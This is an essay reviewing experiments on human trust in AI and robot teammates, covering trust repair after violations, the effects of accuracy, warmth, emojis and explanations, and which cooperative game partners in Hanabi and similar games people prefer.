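The coin game has two players and lasts a few minutes. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment with a team of two people and an AI, which was secretly a person following a script. In each of three missions, the AI did something ethical or unethical, and participants then reported their trust in both teammates. Unethical acts worsened nearly all the measures of trust in the AI, including confidence in it, fear of it and the urge to monitor it, but mostly had little effect on trust in the human teammate. Trust in the AI had returned to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3.

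That recovery doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that one breach damages trust for good. Participants first rated their trust after Mission 1, when they had already seen the AI act, so a return to that level may not match the trust they would have had in an AI that had done nothing wrong. Trust was also not significantly related to how well individuals performed, so a team can evidently distrust its AI on moral grounds and still work about as well, at least for three missions.

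People can also lose trust in an AI when its recommendations contradict its organisation's stated policy. Ghasemaghaei (2026), in *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, gave 349 employees a scenario in which a hiring system's recommendation either matched or contradicted the firm's policy. When it contradicted the policy, employees were more likely to feel that the firm had failed to honour an obligation (a "psychological contract breach"). Those who felt this more strongly had less trust in the AI's integrity and relied less on its recommendation. The reaction was stronger when the stated policy appealed to values.

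Here the AI may have picked a good candidate, but people trust it less because its recommendation contradicted the firm's stated policy. This makes some sense, because an employee who can't rely on the policy has lost her main guide to what the system will do next. The evidence that the contradiction caused a feeling of breach is stronger than the evidence that this feeling reduced trust. Ghasemaghaei varied whether the recommendation contradicted the policy, but only measured the feeling of breach and the loss of trust, so something else may explain why people who reported one also reported the other.

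Among employees who thought of AI as less opaque, trust in its integrity was more likely to lead to reliance, and a feeling of breach did more harm. A firm that explains its system well therefore has more to lose if the system doesn't follow the policy.

### A breach of principle is not a difference of taste

Almost anyone would object to a teammate that proposes cooperation and then keeps the coins for itself. Far fewer would object on principle to an assistant that books meetings in the morning when they prefer the afternoon. Both behaviours are unwanted, but only the first gives people a reason to think the AI will exploit them when it can. The coin game therefore can't measure how much trust an AI loses by having different priorities from its user.

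The experiment by Kox and colleagues comes closer, because nobody in it was selfish. Each of 44 students followed a partner through two simulated military missions, with orders to search the area thoroughly and quickly. In each mission, a bomb went off a few metres ahead. The partner explained in one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

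| Rating | Before | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, sensor error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, chose speed | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, sensor error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, chose speed | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, sensor error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, chose speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Hearing about the sensor fully restored the students' belief in the partner's good will. Hearing about the choice reduced that belief further and made students like the partner less, even though it had been pursuing one of the mission's stated aims. Their ratings of its integrity did not change, so they seem to have concluded that it cared too little about them, not that it was dishonest.

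This is good evidence that a difference in priorities can reduce trust without any greed or broken promise. But the priority was the student's own safety, which most people would consider a moral matter. The wording may also have contributed, since the partner with the weak sensor admitted that it had "failed to advise you correctly", which sounds like an apology, while the one that chose speed admitted no fault. Students were also not significantly less willing to take the partner that chose speed on another mission (2.5 against about 3.0), though 44 people may be too few to detect a difference of that size. These results don't show that an AI with harmless but unwelcome habits would lose as much good will.

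### Apologies, denials, explanations and offers

If people see a failure as an accident and a breach of integrity as a sign of character, an apology should work better after the failure. Apologising for a mistake shows that the robot's designers take it seriously, but apologising for selfishness confirms the selfishness. A denial, if people believe it, removes the evidence of bad character. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) tested this with 82 people in a competitive game where a robot broke a promise and then presented this as either a mistake or deliberate. According to Nagy, they argued that apologies suit failures of competence and denials suit breaches of integrity. Kox and colleagues note that other researchers have found the opposite.

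Nagy compared five responses to each kind of violation in the coin game. The ratings below are out of 7, and each group had 14 to 28 people.

| Robot's response | Moral trust: incompetent | Moral trust: selfish | Would work with it again: incompetent | Would work with it again: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3.86 | 3.09 | 4.00 | 2.62 |
| Apology | 3.76 | 1.90 | 3.43 | 1.77 |
| Denial | 3.75 | 2.45 | 3.71 | 3.07 |
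| Explanation | 3.83 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.64 |
| Offer to compensate | 4.68 | 2.46 | 5.05 | 2.84 |

The published version of the study, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), concludes that compensation works best. Averaged over both violations, people were more willing to work again with a robot that offered compensation than with one that apologised (3.95 against 2.60). But compensation's advantage over silence was about one point after incompetence and only 0.2 after selfishness, and people placed the most moral trust in the selfish robot when it stayed silent. The statistical test showed no evidence that the best response depended on the violation, but with groups this small it could easily have missed such an effect.

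The robot also offered extra coins or a share of its points but never handed them over, and it behaved exactly as before for the rest of the game. The study therefore tested only offers of compensation. The apologies were just as empty, since the robot apologised for keeping its coins and then kept them again. That may be why apologies lowered honesty ratings compared with silence (2.77 against 3.99). A robot that apologised once and then started sharing might do much better.

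Another reason denial is hard to assess here is that Nagy excluded people who gave the wrong answer when asked what the robot had done with its coins in the last two rounds. This removed 7 of the 21 people whose selfish robot insisted that it had contributed. Some of them may have answered wrongly because they believed the robot, in which case the analysis left out the people on whom the denial had worked. For calibration, a denial that works after a real breach is the worst outcome, because it restores trust in a robot that will keep taking the coins.

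Explanations have a similar problem, since they can reveal something worse than the act itself. *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 participants in which an explanation increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. Explaining disobedience may reveal a good reason that the other person couldn't see, whereas explaining a lie mainly makes it clear that the lie was deliberate.

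Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people check boxes that a warehouse robot picked for them. The robot picked three wrong boxes out of ten in all but one condition, and it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. How well apologies and denials worked depended on how much of a mind people had attributed to the robot beforehand. This may help explain why studies of trust repair disagree so often, since one person can hear an apology as remorse and another can hear it as a recorded message. All the robot's violations were mistakes, however, so the experiment can't show whether beliefs about its mind matter more after a breach of principle.

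In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which kind of chatbot apology they preferred. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem-solving and teamwork. They then chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology just said sorry, an explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one focused on the harm to the user.

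People generally preferred explanations, but after the sexist career advice they preferred empathy. They had no clear preference after the invented citation, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether to treat it as a slip or a deception. These preferences suggest that people want to know what caused a malfunction, but want acknowledgement when someone has been wronged. However, every chatbot in the study went on to correct its error, and participants chose between apologies without rating their trust, so the apology they liked best may not be the one that would restore their trust.

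## Experiments that vary reliability and social behaviour together

Separate experiments on an AI's error rate and its manners can show that errors and rudeness each reduce trust, but not whether manners change how much an error matters. To test that, researchers have to cross the two factors, so that each error rate appears with each level of politeness.

Suppose each person rates their trust in one of four assistants from 0 to 100. The accurate assistant gets 80 if it is polite and 70 if it is rude. The inaccurate one gets 60 if it is polite and 50 if it is rude. Rudeness lowers trust by 10 points either way, so the effects of accuracy and politeness add up. But if the rude, inaccurate assistant got 30, rudeness would lower trust by 10 points when the assistant was accurate and by 30 when it wasn't. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one factor depends on the other. Its size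 is the difference between the two drops, 20 points. A researcher who tested only accurate assistants would not discover that rudeness lowers trust more when the assistant is inaccurate.

Interactions between reliability and social behaviour also matter for calibration. A feature helps people tell accurate assistants from inaccurate ones only if it widens the gap in trust between them. A feature that raises trust equally in both leaves the gap unchanged, and one that narrows the gap makes people less sensitive to accuracy.

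Interactions are hard to detect. In a two-by-two design, a main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the other, and it is estimated by comparing one half of the sample with the other. An interaction depends on four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, and its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

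### A teammate called Pixie

Bailey (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, crossed an AI teammate's accuracy with how human it seemed. Each of 44 people looked at 30 Google Earth images and had 90 seconds to name the continent, country and city or state. An AI teammate and a human teammate each offered an answer, and their answers usually differed. Bailey had scripted both. The human was right 30% of the time, and the AI was right 90% of the time for half the participants and 60% for the rest. Participants saw the correct location after each image, so they could track their teammates' accuracy.

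The plain AI just stated its answer in technical language. The human-like one introduced itself as Pixie, said it was pleased to join the team and wrote warmly. For each image, participants marked which teammate had influenced them more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). Bailey treats this as an implicit measure of trust, though it is closer to self-reported reliance.

| AI teammate | Influence at 90% accuracy | Influence at 60% accuracy | Correct answers at 90% | Correct answers at 60% |
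|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.8 | 61.5 | 73% | 46% |
| Human-like | 68.8 | 65.2 | 69% | 54% |

The difference in accuracy changed the plain AI's influence by 15.3 points but the human-like AI's by only 3.6, an interaction of 11.7 points (p = .042). In participants' final ratings, lower accuracy reduced trust in the plain AI by 1.45 points and in the human-like AI by 0.45, but the group averages imply a p-value of only about .08 for that interaction. Participants also liked the human-like AI more.

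The results suggest that people responded less to accuracy when the AI seemed human. They give less support to Bailey's conclusion that human-like design protects trust in an unreliable AI, because the less accurate Pixie was not significantly more influential than the less accurate plain AI (65.2 against 61.5, p = .73). Responding less to accuracy is bad for calibration, but it didn't necessarily lead to overtrust. Even the less accurate AI was right twice as often as the human teammate, so participants had good reason to favour it. All four groups scored lower than they would have by copying the AI every time, which would have earned about 90% with the more accurate AI and 60% with the less accurate one.

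The interaction may be due to the reasons Pixie gave rather than its warmth. Bailey modelled Pixie's replies on how people work out a location from clues such as architecture and road signs, whereas the plain AI gave no such reasons. Participants may have judged Pixie's answers partly on this reasoning, and so paid less attention to its record. The study was also small, with 11 people in each group. It had a good chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about 16 points or more, and studies this small often overestimate the significant effects they find.

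### Emojis

In a second experiment, Bailey recruited 43 people to do a similar task online. The AI was again 90% accurate for some people and 60% accurate for others. Everyone saw ten of its replies with face emojis, ten with icons such as flags and ten with no emojis.

Average trust was between 63 and 66 out of 100 in all six conditions, with no significant effect of emojis and no interaction (p = .57). Emojis made the AI more likeable and slightly raised ratings of its performance. Each person saw all three kinds of reply, so differences between people couldn't hide an effect of emojis. This is fairly good evidence that emojis have little effect on trust in a factual task, even when people like them.

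Accuracy didn't significantly affect these trust ratings either, although people got more answers right with the more accurate AI. On a longer questionnaire after each block of ten images, they even reported more trust in the less accurate one. Bailey suggests that press coverage of ChatGPT's mistakes had made unreliable AI seem familiar. A simpler explanation is that the two groups differed by chance. The groups also reported different general propensities to trust automation (p = .033), which a few map questions seem unlikely to have changed.

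### An AI that suits its partner's style

Some people want warmth and emojis and others don't, so in a third experiment Bailey tried to match the AI to the person. Thirty-one people first answered 20 questions about whether they preferred friendly or formal teammates, and long or short messages. One group then worked with an AI that matched both preferences, another with an AI that was the opposite of both, and a control group with an AI whose style was random. Everyone saw 20 images with the AI at 90% accuracy and 20 at 60%.

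| AI's style | Trust at 90% accuracy | Trust at 60% accuracy | Correct answers at 90% | Correct answers at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 73.3 | 70.6 | 64% | 53% |
| Random | 74.9 | 68.7 | 67% | 51% |
| Opposite | 64.2 | 60.7 | 55% | 46% |

Both style (p = .047) and accuracy (p < .001) affected trust, and their interaction was not significant (p = .25). Style appeared to matter more, since trust was 9 or 10 points lower with the opposite style than with the matched one, but only 3 to 6 points lower at 60% accuracy than at 90%.

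That comparison is likely to understate the effect of accuracy on trust. Each person experienced both accuracy levels in blocks of ten images, so the levels differed by only three right answers per block (nine versus six), and trust from one block could carry over into the next.

A more serious problem is that everyone in the matched group preferred friendly teammates, while most people in the opposite group preferred formal ones. Most participants in both groups must therefore have worked with a friendly AI. People who like formal messages may trust AI less, whatever its style. The two groups also rated the AI as similarly likeable (p = .76), which would be odd if the unwanted style had put people off.

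Bailey also argues that a mismatch lowers trust more than a match raises it, since people trusted the matched AI no more than the one with a random style. But a random style will suit both of a person's preferences a quarter of the time and one of them half the time. The control group's AI therefore already matched about half of people's preferences on average, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the benefit of a match.

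Participants rated the human teammate about 5 points higher when the AI was less accurate, even though the human was right 30% of the time throughout. This result doesn't depend on how Bailey formed the groups. People seem to judge teammates partly by comparing them with each other, so an AI's ratings may depend on who else is on the team.

### Explanations in a team of three

Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, crossed reliability with transparency, which has more to do with predictability than with warmth. fNIRS records brain activity with infrared light. The 38 participants, all students, worked in 19 teams of two people and an AI agent. Each team studied past crimes in Denver and placed pins on a map to show where to send police resources, earning a bonus for each crime the pins "caught".

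The agent placed 12 pins per round, and either student could move them. In the transparent version, it gave a reason for each pin and showed whether its certainty was high or medium. In the other version, it gave no reasons and listed its certainty as unknown. The more reliable agent had high certainty for nine of the 12 pins, and the less reliable one for three. The researchers estimated how much each change affected the students' ratings and behaviour over eight rounds.

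| Outcome | Effect of low transparency | Effect of low reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | −0.30 (p < .001) | −0.31 (p < .001) |
| Trust in the human teammate | −0.13 (p = .012) | −0.04 (p = .41) |
| Perceived performance, 0–20 | −0.33 (p = .37) | −1.07 (p = .005) |
| Agent's pins left in place, of 12 | −0.34 (p = .092) | −0.32 (p = .12) |

Withholding explanations reduced trust in the agent about as much as making it less reliable did. It also reduced the students' trust in each other, perhaps because the whole team had less to discuss. Only low reliability made students think they had performed worse.

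There was no significant interaction, so a student whose agent was both opaque and unreliable would report about 0.61 points less trust. This slightly weakens the case that explanations improve calibration, because explanations that helped students tell good agents from bad ones should have raised trust more when the agent was reliable. But a sample of 38 could easily have missed such an effect.

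Reliance barely changed. Students with the less reliable agent left about 0.3 fewer pins in place on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 fewer to 0.1 more). Eloy and colleagues point out that two people sharing a bonus have to agree before moving a pin, so one student's loss of trust may not show up in what the team does. Teams also saw their scores only at the end of each round.

Larger experiments suggest that explanations can make calibration worse. *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) varied explanations, user control and recommendation quality in two studies of recommender systems, with 526 and 529 people. Explanations and control could lead people to overtrust the system, but less so when its recommendations were worse. Rodriguez argues that a visibly imperfect system encourages people to use their own judgement. That may be true, but it is a weak argument for building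 worse systems, because even if users catch more errors, the system may also make more.

### Does an AI that follows instructions seem more accurate?

These experiments treat reliability and social behaviour as separate influences on trust. In practice, users rarely know an AI's error rate and may guess it from how well the AI does what they want. If an assistant lays out a report exactly as a user asked, the user may assume the figures are right too.

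This is an example of mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Here, perceived alignment would raise perceived reliability, which would raise trust. Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, looked for this pattern in a survey of 312 people in China who had recently used generative AI for software development but weren't professional developers. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7 about whether the AI understood and followed their intentions, how accurate it seemed and how much they trusted it.

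People who rated the AI one standard deviation higher on intention alignment rated it 0.48 standard deviations higher on reliability, with the other predictors held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived reliability was associated with an increase of 0.72 standard deviations in trust. The indirect effect of alignment on trust through perceived reliability was therefore about 0.34 (0.48 × 0.72). The link between alignment and perceived reliability was stronger among people who were confident in their knowledge of the subject, perhaps because they could better judge whether the AI had understood the task.

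However, a survey taken at a single time can't show which of these perceptions came first. If alignment affects trust only through perceived reliability, the correlation between alignment and trust should equal the product of the other two correlations. The same is true if the order is reversed, since people who already trust an AI may assume that it is reliable and therefore that it understood them. It is also true if perceived reliability comes first and raises both of the others, as it might when someone's code runs without errors and she credits the AI with understanding what she meant.

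The published correlations don't fit any of these simple chains well. Alignment correlates with reliability at 0.49, and reliability with trust at 0.66. If alignment were linked to trust only through perceived reliability, the two would correlate at about 0.32, but they correlate at 0.57. A regression on these three correlations attributes about 0.25 of the 0.57 to the route through perceived reliability and leaves 0.32 unexplained. Gong and Gong don't report a direct path from alignment to trust, but their data suggest there may be one. People may value an AI that follows their intentions for reasons other than its apparent accuracy, or people who like an AI may rate it highly on everything.

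The questions also overlap. One of the three statements about trust is that the agent "is reliable when processing my tasks", which will strengthen the link between reliability and trust. One of the statements about alignment is that the agent follows the constraints in the user's prompts, and in programming, ignoring a constraint is often also an error.

An experiment could settle the order by randomly giving people an AI that follows their preferences or an equally accurate one that doesn't. The researchers would tell half of each group how accurate their AI was. If the mismatched AI lost trust only among people who weren't told its accuracy, perceived reliability would explain the loss. If it lost as much trust among people who knew the figure, they would be objecting to the mismatch itself.

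### Crossing reliability with preference match

Few experiments seem to have crossed an AI's reliability with how well its weighting of goals matches its user's. In Bailey's task, everyone wanted the right location, so only the style of the messages could match or miss their preferences. In the search game, Bhat and colleagues varied how the robot weighed health against time but not how accurately it read the scans. Kox and colleagues compared a sensor error with a deliberate choice but never combined the two in one mission.

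Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closer to a crossed design, but both of their factors were kinds of alignment. They gave 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The first adviser recommended the option that fitted the person's values, but for other reasons. The second argued from the person's values but reached the opposite decision, and the third matched on both. When choosing whom to ask, people most often picked the second adviser (40% of choices). No adviser mismatched on both, so Park and colleagues couldn't test whether reasons matter more when the decision is unwelcome. They also couldn't vary reliability, because the dilemmas had no correct answers.

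An experiment could use the route recommendations from the icy lanes example. Researchers would first measure how each person weighs safety against speed. To avoid the problem with Bailey's groups, they would then randomly assign people within the cautious group and within the hurried group to an AI with the same priorities or the opposite ones. The AI would be accurate on 90 or 70 of 100 trips, and opposite priorities would make 20 of the accurate recommendations unsuitable for the user. The AI would therefore serve its user on the following number of trips:

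| AI's priorities | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 90 | 70 |
| Opposite to the user's | 70 | 50 |

Two of these AIs do what the user wants 70 times in 100. In the other 30, one makes 30 mistakes, while the other makes 10 mistakes and 20 choices she doesn't want. If each failure harms her equally by her own priorities, any difference in how much users trust the two AIs would show whether people penalise unwanted choices more heavily than mistakes.

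Comparing all four groups would test for an interaction between accuracy and priorities. If trust depended only on usefulness, opposite priorities would lower it by 20 points at either level of accuracy. The drop might be larger when the AI is accurate, because its user can't attribute an icy lane to a mistake, or smaller, if she assumes that such a competent system has information she lacks.

For this to work, participants would need to depend on the AI for information and to see after each trip whether it had made a mistake or had prioritized something other than their preferences. The researchers should record trust, liking, perceived accuracy and how often participants follow the AI's advice. If ratings varied as much as in Bailey's first experiment, detecting a 5-point main effect would take about 100 participants, and a 5-point interaction about 400.

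## Game partners that score well and are still disliked

The proposed navigation experiment would compare AIs that help their users equally often but fail them in different ways. Researchers have come close to this in cooperative games by pairing people with AI partners that earn similar scores but play very differently. In most of these games, both players share the goal of a high team score, so the AI can't have the wrong goal, but it can still play in ways that people can't follow or keep getting in their way.

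### One hint in Hanabi

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a card game in which two players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a token to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that isn't next in its pile, and the third such mistake ends the game. A perfect score is 25.

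Suppose the red pile contains only the 1, and a player knows nothing about her five cards. Her partner points to one of them and says it is red. The deck has ten red cards (three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5), and one of the 1s is already on the table. If she can't see any other red cards, hers is one of the remaining nine, and only the two 2s would fit. Going by the literal hint, playing the card has a 2 in 9 (22%) chance of working.

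A hint in Hanabi tells a player something about her cards, but she can also ask why her partner spent a token on it. If both players follow the convention that pointing to a single card means "play it", she can play that card with confidence. Another partner might mean something else. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) mentions AI agents that use colour hints to tell their partner to discard her fifth card. The hint is true under either convention, but a person who takes such an agent's hint to mean "play it" will probably lose a life.

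Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, estimated how much players get from hints beyond their literal content. They calculated how often cards would be expected to fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. In 425 games between people, the expected failure rate was 31.4%, but the actual rate was only 5.3%. Some of this difference may come from partners hinting at playable cards, without any agreed code. But these games came from a website whose players study a published set of conventions, which *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes as a collection of techniques that players combine and adapt.

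AI agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves also develop conventions that other players may be unable to understand. Siu and colleagues list one agent that averages 24.0 points with a copy of itself but only 3.0 with agents it did not train with.

### A rule-based partner and a learned one

In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared two of the strongest Hanabi agents of the time as partners for people. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game through a training method meant to prevent private conventions, and it averages 22.5 points with unfamiliar AI partners. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play and to score better with it.

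Twenty-nine adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Only mental workload showed no clear difference, and some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up cooperating with it. One player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after Other-Play failed to act on several hints.

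The 19 players who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 gave Other-Play lower ratings for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other 10 did, mostly by more than a standard deviation. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they can't interpret. They also note that experience correlated with higher scores only in games with SmartBot, but this is weak support because the correlations, 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, are too close to show a real difference.

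Experts may have missed a partner that could use hints that point to one card but refer to another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), a later comparison of human and AI play, found that people's main advantage in using conventions comes from these hints. When people played a card just after a colour hint to a different card, they failed 61 percentage points less often than the literal odds predicted. For the most advanced learned agent, the difference was 14 points. An expert who gives an AI such a hint may therefore wait for a play the AI doesn't make. However, these situations make up less than 3% of people's plays, and the agents learned by a different method from Other-Play. The most advanced agent averaged 24.16 points with a copy of itself, compared with 18.52 for human pairs, so an agent can play very well without these conventions.

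The 2021 study tested only one learned agent, so it can't show that people dislike learned agents in general. It also found no significant difference in score, which doesn't prove that the teams did equally well. The researchers did not control which decks people got, and nobody reached a perfect score with Other-Play.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ranking with different agents. In the study, 94 students played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, and rated these partners' cooperativity at 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4 respectively on a scale from 1 to 6. But the learned agent had trained with only one partner, and such agents tend to play badly with anyone else. The researchers didn't match the partners on score, so students may have disliked the learned agent because it lost them games.

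### What predicted people's ratings

With more agents, researchers can study which features of an AI's play predict how people rate it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) did this with 241 Hanabi players, who rated their AI partner on six items, including one about trust. The researchers combined the answers into a single teamwork rating.

The team's final score correlated with this rating at 0.350, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation (0.350²). Without the one agent that played at random, the correlation fell to 0.203, and the score accounted for only about 4%.

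The random agent strengthens the correlation so much presumably because it scored badly and annoyed nearly everyone. Scores can help a developer rule out a hopeless partner, but they are little help in predicting which of several competent partners people will want.

The scores an agent earned with a copy of itself or with other AIs were only weak to moderate predictors of its ratings. The study's results suggest that developers should also train agents to avoid moves that look irrational to a person, even if those moves don't hurt the score. Some learned agents were among the best rated. They were trained with off-belief learning, which first teaches an agent to read its partner's actions only for their literal content. People therefore probably disliked Other-Play in 2021 more for how it played than for being a learned agent.

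People often prefer a partner that scores much better than the others. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three AI partners. Teams averaged 476 points with the best-scoring partner and 370 and 356 with the other two, and 48 people (73%) ranked the best-scoring one first. It's hard to say how much the score mattered, because the researchers designed that partner to predict people's intentions, and people may have liked it for the same behaviour that raised the score.

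### An agent that takes its partner's targets

In Hanabi, a partner's style is hard to separate from its skill because any change to how an agent gives hints affects both. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead tested small changes to one basic agent. (Lukas Mayer is not the Mayer of the 1995 model of trust.) In the game, a person and an AI steer around a circular field to collect moving targets worth different numbers of points. Both try to maximise the team's total, and only one of them can collect each target.

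The 287 participants each played with two of five agents, once with at most five targets on the field and once with at most 15. Each time, they chose which of the two they preferred. All five agents planned up to three targets ahead but differed in how they accounted for the person. Like Omit, the last three agents in the table also avoided the person's targets.

| Agent | How it treats the person | Preferred, few targets | Preferred, many targets |
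|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores what the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets the person is about to collect | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also pauses between targets, as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

When targets were scarce, teams with the Ignorant agent had the highest average score, closely followed by teams with Omit. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but not significantly. Although the two agents did about equally well, people were about three times as likely to choose Omit. Each agent appeared in roughly 115 pairings per condition, which gives the Ignorant agent's figures a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, too small for chance to explain how much more often people chose Omit.

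To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues used a model that gives each agent a total based on its features, such as how often it took the person's targets. The larger the difference between two agents' totals, the more likely people are to choose the one with the higher total. For agents X and Y:

log [P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values for one feature, X₂ and Y₂ their values for another, and so on. The weight β shows how much each feature matters, and a negative weight means people prefer less of that feature. β₀ accounts for a general tendency to favour the agent people played with first.

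The AI "steals" a target when it collects one that the person had marked first. When there were few targets, steals had a weight of −0.745. If agent X is one unit higher on steals than an otherwise identical agent, the odds of choosing X are e^−0.745, or about 0.47 to 1. X's chance of being the favourite therefore drops from 50% to 32%.

The researchers measured the strength of the evidence for each feature with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without the feature. Values above 3 count as moderate evidence that the feature matters, values below 1/3 as moderate evidence that it doesn't, and values in between as inconclusive.

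| Feature | Weight, few targets | Bayes factor | Weight, many targets | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals by the AI | −0.745 | 8,102 | −0.201 | 2.5 |
| Gap between the two players' scores | −0.300 | 7.1 | −0.468 | 272 |
| Person's score | 0.258 | 1.2 | 0.131 | 1.3 |
| AI's score | 0.325 | 1.4 | 0.058 | 0.8 |

People avoided agents that took their targets, at least when targets were scarce. They also avoided agents whose score was very different from their own, and seemed to mind falling behind more than getting ahead. Neither player's score predicted which agent people chose, but the Bayes factors for the scores are all close to 1, so this doesn't show that scores are irrelevant. The effects of the scores are also hard to separate from the effect of the gap between them, because when the AI is ahead, the gap is its score minus the person's.

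Participants noticed when a considerate agent played badly. The Bottom-Feeder goes for the least valuable targets, which leaves the good ones for the person when there are only five targets but wastes the AI's time when there are 15. The share of participants who preferred it fell from 67% with five targets to 44% with 15, and they rated it the least competent of the five agents when there were 15 targets.

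People also gave up almost no points by choosing Omit over the Ignorant agent. The study therefore shows only that people want a considerate partner when it scores about as well, not that they would sacrifice a good team score for one. The same is true of SmartBot and Other-Play. To learn how many points people would give up, researchers would have to make the considerate agent gradually worse at the game until people stopped choosing it.

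### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often find that people's first impressions of one another rest on warmth (whether someone has good intentions) and competence (whether they can carry them out). In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested whether these judgements also explain which AI partners people want. Across three experiments, 501 people played Coins, a game in which each player has a colour and picks up coins in a small room. In the original version, a player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

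The researchers trained selfish agents to maximise only their own points, and prosocial agents to raise the other player's points as well. They then made a second version of each that acted at random half the time, which gave them a skilful and a clumsy agent of each type. Unlike Pixie, which sent friendly messages, these agents did not talk, so they could show warmth only through their actions.

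In the first two experiments, people played with all four agents and compared them in pairs. They preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful selfish one. They were more likely to prefer an agent they rated as warmer. If warmth was equal, they were slightly less likely to prefer the agent they rated as more competent.

McKee and colleagues did not expect competence to count against an agent, and they don't settle on a reason why it did. A likely explanation is that a selfish partner does more harm when it is skilful, because it reaches more of the other player's coins. If so, people were reacting reasonably, and competence shouldn't count against a partner who is on their side.

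The results from Hanabi fit this explanation. Attig and colleagues found that students' ratings of a partner's cooperativity correlated more strongly with its perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84) than with its perceived warmth (0.43 to 0.59). Hanabi players share a score, so they have little reason to doubt their partner's intentions and more reason to care about its skill. In Coins, by contrast, the partner can gain at the person's expense.

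In the first Coins experiment, people's own scores explained about 36% of the variation in their preferences, while warmth and competence together explained about 44%. People who preferred a high-scoring partner may simply have wanted one who took fewer of their coins.

The third experiment measured behavior as well as stated opinions. Each of 301 people played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of staying with the agent by 2.1, enough to raise a 50% chance to 68%. Perceived competence made no significant difference (p = .88).

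Choosing to stay with a partner in that experiment may not measure reliance alone, because some people may have stayed with a warm agent for the pleasure of playing with it, without expecting to earn more. No one could lose points. A person earned three points for picking up any coin and two when her partner picked up a coin of the partner's own colour, so even a generous partner raised her score only by reaching coins she would have missed.

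### Do people distrust these partners, or just dislike them?

Researchers sometimes present these results as evidence about trust, but few of the studies measured trust separately. Mayer and colleagues asked whether the agent was competent, fun and easy to play with, but not whether people trusted it. The study of 241 Hanabi players combined trust with five other items. Attig and colleagues didn't measure trust in their Hanabi experiment, but in their studies of chatbots and a trip planner for electric cars, correlations between perceived cooperativity and perceived trustworthiness ranged from 0.57 to 0.76. The two are related, but a person can still find an AI cooperative without trusting it much, or the other way round.

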